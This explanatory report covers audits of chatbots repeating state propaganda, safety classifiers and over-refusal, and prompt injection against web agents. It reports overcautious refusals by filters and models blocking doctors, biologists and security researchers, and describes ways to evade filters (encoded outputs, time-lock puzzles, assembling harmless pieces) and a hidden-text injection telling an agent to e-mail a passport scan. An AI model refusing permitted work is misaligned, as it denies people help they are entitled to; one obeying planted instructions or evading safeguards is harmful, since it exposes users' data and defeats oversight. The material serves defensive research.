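The results for individual chatbots are also hard to explain with either theory. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers but never cited Pravda. Copilot made 28 of the 34 Pravda citations but seldom endorsed the claims. Counting links to a propaganda site is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a chatbot repeats propaganda. The links can still do some harm, because a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

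When NewsGuard tested the network's claims again in May 2025, the chatbots failed 24% of the time, counting both refusals and false answers (*May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but Sadeghi writes that they still repeated Russian claims and now cited other unreliable sources for them.

### Larger and later tests

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six chatbots Americans use most, with web access on.

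One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the question. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it began with an accurate reply, analysed the claim or its sources correctly and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer muddled if it did only some of this and a complete failure if it did none.

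Chatbots had fewer complete failures than ordinary search engines. The comparison is a little rough, because a page of search results passed if it contained a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not anyone would click on it. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. The comparison is still useful for judging the chatbots' mistakes, because someone who gives up on a chatbot will probably use a search engine instead.

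The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than either. Google's debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. NPR's example of a muddled answer supports the second point only a little. Meta AI told a user that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such report. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

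The largest test is by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they explain that their software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news about Ukraine. They put these to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

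They also measured how often models presented the Kremlin's view without correcting it and how often they cited Kremlin-linked sites. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time, but often did not. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

### Why the figures disagree

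The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. NewsGuard asks about false claims that are already spreading. Its monthly audits ask about each claim in three ways, which Euronews (2025) describes as neutral, leading and malicious. A malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as a propagandist might. The average therefore combines answers to questions a curious reader might ask with answers to requests for propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues asked only plain yes-or-no questions, and Greene and Shapiro included many questions that an ordinary reader might ask.

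The topic of a question matters too. In a study of chatbots' sources by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. The institute counted citations, not false claims. Small changes in wording can also matter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on fresh news that found them acutely fragile when a prompt was imperfect.

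The number of different questions in an audit matters more than the number of answers. Asking one question 32 times, as Alyukov and colleagues did, shows how consistent the chatbots are but not how they would handle another question. NewsGuard's monthly audits use only ten claims, so a single claim that fools every chatbot can add up to ten percentage points to the measured rate of false answers. Greene and Shapiro largely avoid this problem in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) by using 6,000 questions, and they also criticise earlier audits for not explaining how their questions were chosen.

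The same answer can count as a success or a failure depending on how it is scored. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer supported the false claim, so a vague answer or a refusal counted in the chatbot's favour, whereas NPR counted muddled answers against the chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of failing, in its March audit, to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. If so, the audit's 33% figure is too high, but NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and coding rules, so outsiders can't work out by how much.

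The date of a test affects what the chatbot can find. Developers have given chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts since August 2024, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Web access exposes a chatbot to planted pages, but also to corrections. NewsGuard published its report on the Pravda network before Alyukov and colleagues reused its questions, and that report may have helped the chatbots. Corrections don't always help, though. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

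Most of these results are also for English. NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, again counting refusals as failures (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). According to Sadeghi, other testers found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. A topic covered thoroughly by English-language newspapers may be a data void in Gaelic.

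None of the audits shows how often real users receive planted falsehoods, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask the questions that produce them. Greene and Shapiro come closest by asking ordinary questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would show this better than another audit would.

### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

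A chatbot that doesn't answer cannot repeat a lie, so refusal seems an obvious defence. NewsGuard's monthly audits can help test this because chatbots largely stopped refusing while the audits were running. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the rate at which chatbots gave no answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff".

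The headline leaves out how often the chatbots debunked the false claim. Every reply in the audit is a non-response, a repetition of the claim or a debunk, so subtracting the percentages for the first two from 100% gives the debunk rate.

| Share of replies | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the false claim | 51% | 65% |
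| False, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

For every 100 questions, users got 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones in 2025 than in 2024. Whether that is progress depends on how bad a false answer is. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, no answer scores zero and a false answer loses *c* points. The total for 100 questions was then 51 − 18*c* points in 2024 and 65 − 35*c* in 2025. The scores are equal when *c* is 14/17, or about 0.82. Someone who thinks a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good should slightly prefer the 2024 chatbots, by 33 points to 30. The preference would be much stronger for medical advice, where a false answer could be far worse than none.

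NewsGuard's "fail rate" leads to the opposite conclusion. It counts a non-response as a failure, like a false answer, so it fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges this in its press release but says the older rate was higher only because chatbots had been cautious. Treating the two failures as equal is hard to defend. Users who get no answer know they still need one, but they may stop looking after a false answer. Refusing is also a good reply to a propagandist who asks for a false article, yet NewsGuard counts it as a failure.

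Answering more questions explains only about half of the rise in falsehoods. If the chatbots of 2024 had answered every question, and had been wrong as often as they were on the ones they did answer, 26% of their replies would have been false. That accounts for 8 of the 17 additional percentage points. The other 9 arose because the chatbots of 2025 were wrong more often when they answered. They may have become worse at judging sources, or the questions that chatbots used to refuse may have been the hardest. These explanations can't be separated using the totals alone.

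Results for individual chatbots suggest that much more than refusal affects how often they repeat false claims. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity had not refused any prompts in 2024, so fewer refusals can't explain the change. Claude answered every prompt in August 2025 and repeated false claims in only three of 30 answers, or 10%. That sample is too small for Claude's exact rank to mean much, but the result shows that a chatbot can answer every prompt without being wrong a third of the time.

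Comparing two single months is also unreliable. For June 2025, Talbot and Olson (2025) counted 94 false answers (28%), 38 non-responses (12%) and 198 debunks among 330 replies in *AI False Claims Monitor*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20% false answers and 5% non-responses for July. Both rates fell from June to July, which a simple trade-off between refusals and falsehoods would not predict. The rate of false answers then rose by 15 percentage points in August, nearly as much as it had risen over the whole year.

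NewsGuard suggests that results were better in July because there was less breaking news. In June, Israel and Iran were at war, and false claims spread before anyone could check them. Six of 11 chatbots repeated a claim that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying to Iran. Reliable newspapers, including The Telegraph, had also reported it. Whoever started the rumour, it spread through newspapers and chatbots mostly by honest error. The monthly audits therefore measure how well chatbots handle false news in general, and they overstate how often planted falsehoods reach chatbot answers.

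NewsGuard's commercial interest is another reason for some caution, because alarming results help sell its products. It sells AI companies tests of their models and licenses them its database of false claims, as its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises. On 10 March 2025, four days after publishing its audit of the Pravda network, NewsGuard (2025) launched a paid service to protect models from foreign influence operations. But NewsGuard also supplied the false stories and fact-checks for NPR's much more reassuring test, so its commercial interest can't explain all of the disagreement.

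### Refusal or better judgement?

Refusals can't explain NPR's good result. NPR's scoring doesn't count a refusal as a debunk, so three-quarters of the answers must have contained an accurate reply and a sound account of the claim or its sources. Refusals could partly explain the other low figures. Greene and Shapiro's rate of agreement with the Kremlin, for example, could have stayed below 10% partly because a refusal doesn't count as agreement. Their finding that Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view is better evidence of judgement.

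When chatbots assess the evidence for a claim, they can give users information that a refusal would withhold. Asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunks that existed only in Turkish. He also gets better answers when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again.

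Whether chatbots' judgement has improved since 2025 is much less certain. NewsGuard's July 2025 audit also found that chatbots debunked false claims 75% of the time, even though some of its prompts were malicious. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims they were asked about. That leaves at most 72% for debunks, which is close to the figure that NPR considered surprisingly good six months later, despite the two organisations' different headlines.

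A chatbot's judgement also depends on the sources available to it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successes. NewsGuard noticed in July 2025 that chatbots seemed to treat the repetition of a claim as a sign that it was true, a weakness that a network of copied sites exploits.

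When the evidence is poor, a chatbot can still search and then decline to judge a claim, which is more useful than refusing to discuss the topic. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no fact-check to find. The chatbot can then say that it found the claim only on sites that copy one another and that nobody has confirmed it. The user learns where the claim comes from and can check again the next day.

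## Can filters stop attacks without blocking ordinary requests?

A filter, usually a classifier, can stop most known attacks on a narrow subject such as chemical weapons while blocking well under 1% of all requests. A filter that covers a whole field blocks more ordinary requests, mostly from people who work in that field.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier scores each text by estimating how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores above it. For example, a question about baking bread might score 0.01, a question about how nerve gas affects the body 0.4, and a request for instructions for making the gas 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 would block only the request for instructions. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch more disguised attacks, which tend to have middling scores, but would also block the medical question.

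Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, as with Anthropic's wide safety margin. If a better classifier makes the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap less, the developer can catch more attacks and also block fewer ordinary requests.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and that a filter catches 95% of them, or 950. If it also blocks 1% of the other 999,000 requests, it blocks 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked requests are then attacks.

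With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would block 999 legitimate requests, and about 49% of blocked requests would be attacks. Getting this result takes a better classifier, because raising the threshold alone would let more attacks through. If only 100 in a million requests were attacks, even the better filter would catch 95 of them and block about 1,000 legitimate requests, so attacks' share of blocked requests would fall back to about 9%.

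### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to build such filters from written rules. The researchers call the rules a constitution, but it is separate from the statement of values that Anthropic uses to train its chatbot. The rules for chemical weapons list forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

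A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each subject. Software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on the results and on a large set of harmless conversations. One classifier checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer rewrites the rules and generates new examples.

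The first version of the filter was very hard to break but far too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filter refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website.

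A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, did much better. Anthropic later reported that it reduced the success rate of a large collection of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. But the collection of jailbreaks was fixed, so nobody could revise a failed attempt and try again. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 4.4%.

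Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. This is good evidence that developers can improve a filter and not just move its threshold.

### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presented a successor that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A first check monitors every conversation. It needs almost no extra computing because it uses the chatbot's own activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while writing. The check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate classifier, so wrongly flagging a harmless conversation usually adds some computing time instead of causing a refusal.

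Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anyone, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. They also compared it with three other designs. A "serious weakness" in the table is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
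|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, using activations | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The paper's summary compares the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by almost seven-eighths. The paper's own comparison with the researchers' newer copy of the older design, which refused only 0.073%, suggests a fall of about a third. The reduction in computing is much more impressive. The robustness ranking is less certain because it rests on counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses, and one lucky attacker could have changed the order of the last three.

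A flagged share of 0.05% is 500 requests per million, including any real attacks, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%. Real attacks on this subject are also probably rarer than the 1,000 per million in the example above, unless the filter misses most of them.

### When the filter covers a whole field

The low figures from these experiments depend on narrow rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase in refusals caused by the rules for chemical weapons alone.

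In June 2026, Anthropic put much broader filters on Claude Fable 5, covering cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above. The system sends a flagged request to an older, weaker model and notifies the user. This makes a false positive less disruptive than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

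Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology at first. Harmless and harmful research can look the same. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Anthropic thought that helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the whole model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary block but a weaker one for a permanent block, which would keep restricting biologists so that everyone else could use the model.

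In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced interventions on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. People should now be able to ask about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no rate for the ones it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from letting more of those requests through.

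Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a further reduction in September, of about 60% in cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in software, though not write programs that exploit them. This change helps users as much as a better classifier would, but it isn't evidence that the classifier has become more accurate. Anthropic also says that the new model's filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

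The company has lost some goodwill over the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce false positives, though the customers who complain may not be the ones false positives harm most.

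### How researchers measure over-refusal

A chatbot can rarely refuse harmless requests in real traffic and still have a serious problem, because most people never ask about anything that sounds dangerous. Researchers therefore also test chatbots on harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may refuse it.

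XSTest, an early benchmark of this kind, has 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000, in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). XSTest is now too easy. In August 2026, Jordan gave XSTest and a difficult selection from OR-Bench to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models themselves refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, 6% to 33% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, and 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer benchmark.

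Jordan also counted the models' own refusals separately from requests that the company's filter blocked. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4%, which brings the total to 23.6%, the third highest. The other five models had few or no filter blocks.

A developer's report of how often a model refuses harmless requests may not show how often users are blocked. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That may well be true, but Mythos 5.1 is the version with relaxed filters for approved users. The public version has stricter filters, which can block requests that the model would have answered.

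Some researchers count refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, but this can be inaccurate. Jordan found that it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% when two AI judges read the whole answers, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The method undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style.

These benchmarks don't show how often ordinary users get blocked, because they use prompts chosen to be difficult. A developer might also disagree that all the prompts are harmless. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and finding which subjects lead models to block harmless requests.

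### Who loses most

Filters are more likely to block harmless requests from people whose work involves dangerous-sounding subjects. In a sample of 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, Sharma and colleagues found that their filter blocked 3.4% that the chatbot would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals among users in general. The chatbot already refused another 3.6% without the filter.

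Filters can also block security researchers, because testing a system's defences involves much the same steps as attacking it. SC Media reported over 30 complaints in April 2026 about Anthropic's coding tool, including some about blocked cybersecurity teaching material and protein structure work. The complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people whose requests go through have no reason to complain.

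A filter that reacts to the subject of a request can block doctors, who have to ask about overdoses and poisons. People who write about extremism probably face the same problem. An honest account of how a terrorist group recruits has to describe its slogans and arguments, so the filter would treat a historian's request the same way as a recruiter's.

Explaining oneself doesn't always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt mentioned a legal role or authority, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which saying the work was authorised also increased refusals. A lawyer or security tester who honestly describes the job may therefore be refused more often than one who doesn't mention it. Perhaps the models have learned that people with bad intentions often claim to have permission.

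Some developers now check who the user is instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, and the company has a similar programme for the life sciences. These checks help because a filter that checks only the wording of a request cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons maker who sends the same one.

Relaxing filters only for verified users can exclude people with legitimate requests. In September 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model with relaxed filters only to a set of American organisations, though it planned to expand access. A student in Nairobi or an amateur who finds bugs at weekends may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

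### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Computer scientists have proved that no filter can be perfect in general. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Doing something forbidden is such a property, so no filter can correctly judge every program a chatbot might read or write.

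The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and give a second argument for texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can write its answer in any code the user requests, and that the filter has access to the answer but not the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter could guarantee that no forbidden text gets through only by blocking everything.

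Their third argument is that someone can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect this, however accurately it classifies each piece. Glukhov and colleagues note that the person must already know how the pieces fit together. Any forbidden text can be assembled from permitted letters, for example, but only by someone who knows what to write. The argument therefore raises more concern about experts than about the amateurs whom weapons filters are mainly meant to stop.

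*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that some models have no efficient filter for incoming requests. A filter normally has to be much faster than the model it protects, or running it would cost too much. The proof uses "time-lock puzzles", which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. If a harmful instruction is locked inside such a puzzle, a slow and powerful model can work it out, but a fast filter can't distinguish the puzzle from harmless text. The paper also proves a related result for filters on answers.

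The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, but they reply that flaws that looked purely theoretical have become real problems before. In their example, someone used such a flaw in 2016 to steal over $60 million in the digital currency Ethereum. That is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but it doesn't show how many attacks a filter will miss in practice, and a filter could stop 95% of attacks without contradicting these proofs.

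The newest filters also fall partly outside the proofs' assumptions. Ball and colleagues consider filters without access to the model's internals, but the 2026 design uses the model's activations. The second argument of Glukhov and colleagues concerns filters that check only the answer, while the 2026 design also checks the request. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that the new design will fail, though it still has no guarantee of success.

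Attackers can still combine harmless pieces into something harmful, and the available remedies have drawbacks. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This requires giving up some privacy, and the company later announced a system that lets business customers store the data themselves. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with different permissions for trusted and untrusted users. The verification programmes take a similar approach.

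Researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have defeated many published ones. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test before the model's release. A filter that delays attackers is still useful if the developer watches for them and fixes the weaknesses they find.

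### Weapons and politics

All of these results concern dangers that experts can describe fairly precisely. Chemists may disagree about borderline cases, but they mostly agree on which chemicals are restricted and what it means to purify them. A developer can turn that agreement into a rule, generate examples and check whether the classifier learned it. People don't agree nearly as much about which political claims are dangerous, and rules about them can change quickly, as Facebook's did on the origin of COVID-19.

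A classifier can recognise weapon-making instructions from their text alone, but it usually can't recognise a political lie that way. The false story about a Danish F-16 instructor killed in Ukraine read like an ordinary news report, and only evidence from elsewhere showed that he didn't exist. A filter would have to look up that evidence, and a chatbot that can do so might as well tell the user what it found.

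A filter on propaganda would also block more legitimate requests than a filter on weapons instructions. Very few people have a legitimate need for complete instructions for making nerve gas, so a narrow filter blocks little of value. But most people who ask whether Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha are probably curious, worried or trying to correct a relative, and they use the same words as someone who wants to spread the lie. Blocking the question would withhold the correction from nearly everyone who asks and only inconvenience a few propagandists, who could write the lie themselves.

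The harm from a single failure also depends on the subject. One complete set of weapon instructions might contribute to many deaths, which can justify blocking many innocent requests. One false answer about sanctions does much less damage, and other sources can correct it later. Political falsehoods can do great harm when millions of people believe them, but that is a reason to improve the answers rather than refuse to answer.

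Finally, a filter built from written rules can easily be changed to block new subjects. Sharma and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one when new weapons emerge. But a government could use the same method to stop chatbots from criticizing its leaders, and some models already refuse requests for such criticism. Limiting filters to a short, public list of technical dangers would make such a change easier to notice.

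Filters may still help a little against political manipulation if they screen for conduct instead of opinions. For example, a request to rewrite one article under fifty invented bylines for fifty invented newspapers is suspicious whatever the article says.

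## Can an AI agent read hostile web pages without obeying them?

An AI agent can read a hostile web page fairly safely if its designers prevent the page's text from determining what the agent does. The agent can still open any site, so this protection does little to restrict its sources. But it doesn't stop the agent from believing a lie on the page.

### One stream of text

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon (the Alba, the Brisa and the Cais), book the best one for two nights at no more than €300, and e-mail the receipt to her sister. The agent can open web pages, pay with her saved card, and read and send her e-mail. Someone has added white text on a white background to the Brisa's review page, telling AI assistants to e-mail the guest's passport scan to a "check-in desk" before booking. The traveller would never see this text, but the model receives it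 with the rest of the page.

The line may work because a language model has no separate place for commands. Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the typed text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that LLMs instead process trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr says that the model has to work out which parts are instructions. He says models have become better at this but are still very far from reliable.

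An attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a place to post text that the agent will read. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, give the example of a hotel review, and Anthropic points out that every page, advertisement or script a browser agent loads could carry an attack. Ma and colleagues distinguish attacks meant to make the agent do something the user never requested, such as sending the user's passport scan, from attacks meant to change the details of a requested action, such as who receives a payment.

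### Training the model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to prioritise its developer's and user's instructions over lower-authority text, such as a web page. This defence doesn't restrict which sources the agent can read. But the model learns the ranking through training, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the resulting protection probabilistic at best. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

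Models have nevertheless improved a great deal. Willison (2025) reports that 23.6% of attacks on Anthropic's Chrome extension succeeded in August 2025 tests, before Anthropic added safeguards. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it would not be very surprising if the true rate were 2%.

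Persistent attackers do much better against some agents. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have reached 86%. The agent therefore probably resisted almost everything in some scenarios and gave way quickly in others.

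*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest of these tests, a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 worked. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and met certain conditions for concealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. The competition may overstate the risk from strangers, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and someone who plants a hotel review cannot. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a higher average success rate of 19.6%, but its tests include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

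Even a low success rate for attacks matters when many agents read the same page. If an instruction hidden in a review page works on one agent in 200, and 10,000 agents visit the page, the attacker would steal 50 passport scans.

Classifiers that look for hidden instructions have a similar problem, because attackers can rewrite the attacks that get caught. Ma and colleagues tested a classifier that blocked every attack in a fixed collection. After their software revised the attacks based only on whether each one had worked, 28% succeeded.

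### Approved sites and permission prompts

A developer could let the agent open only approved sites, but this defence restricts the agent's sources the most. A list of three large booking sites would exclude the Cais's own website and a local blogger who complains about the noise there. It might not stop the attack, because strangers write the reviews on approved sites too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that redirected agents through trusted platforms such as Reddit.

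*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists asking the user before important actions among the standard defences. This leaves the agent free to read anything, and the traveller would probably notice a request to send her passport scan to a stranger. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people approve prompts they don't understand. Someone who answers twenty prompts a day will probably stop reading them.

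Developers also have to know which actions need the user's approval. Anthropic's coding tool asked before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the tool read secret keys and send them out as part of the address it pinged.

### Separating private data, strangers' text and outside actions

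The passport attack requires private data, text from a stranger and a way to send something out. ChatGPT's Mac app once combined all three. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious page could plant an instruction in the app's stored memories. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker in the web address of an invisible image. Removing any one of the three elements would have stopped the theft.

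*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The traveller could follow this rule by using two agents. The first, without access to her card or e-mail, would read any number of reviews and report back. She would then choose a hotel, and the second agent, which had read no reviews, would book it. The agents could still use every source, but the traveller would have to do some of the work herself.

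### How CaMeL books a hotel

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) automates much of this division. Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and others introduced it in the March 2025 paper "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design". It builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023.

The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The second model, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no tools. It can only return a value, such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan and operates the tools. For the traveller, a simplified plan might be:

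```
reviews = read_pages(["Alba", "Brisa", "Cais"])
choice  = ask_reader("Which hotel has the best reviews?", reviews)
receipt = book(choice, nights=2, max_price=300)
send_email(to=sister, text=receipt)
```

The planner writes all four lines before the agent opens a single page. When the interpreter reaches the second line, the reader sees the hidden instruction and may well try to follow it. But the reader can't send e-mail, and the planner never sees the reader's answer. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that an injection can only change the value of a variable. In this plan that variable is *choice*, so the attacker might get the Brisa booked but can't get the passport scan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point in its formal analysis: instructions hidden in untrusted text cannot make a planner call a tool if the planner never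 sees that text.

This separation isn't enough when the plan has to use information from a page. Suppose the traveller had also asked the agent to send her passport scan to the check-in address on the hotel's website. The plan would then legitimately include sending the scan, and the attacker would only need to supply a different address.

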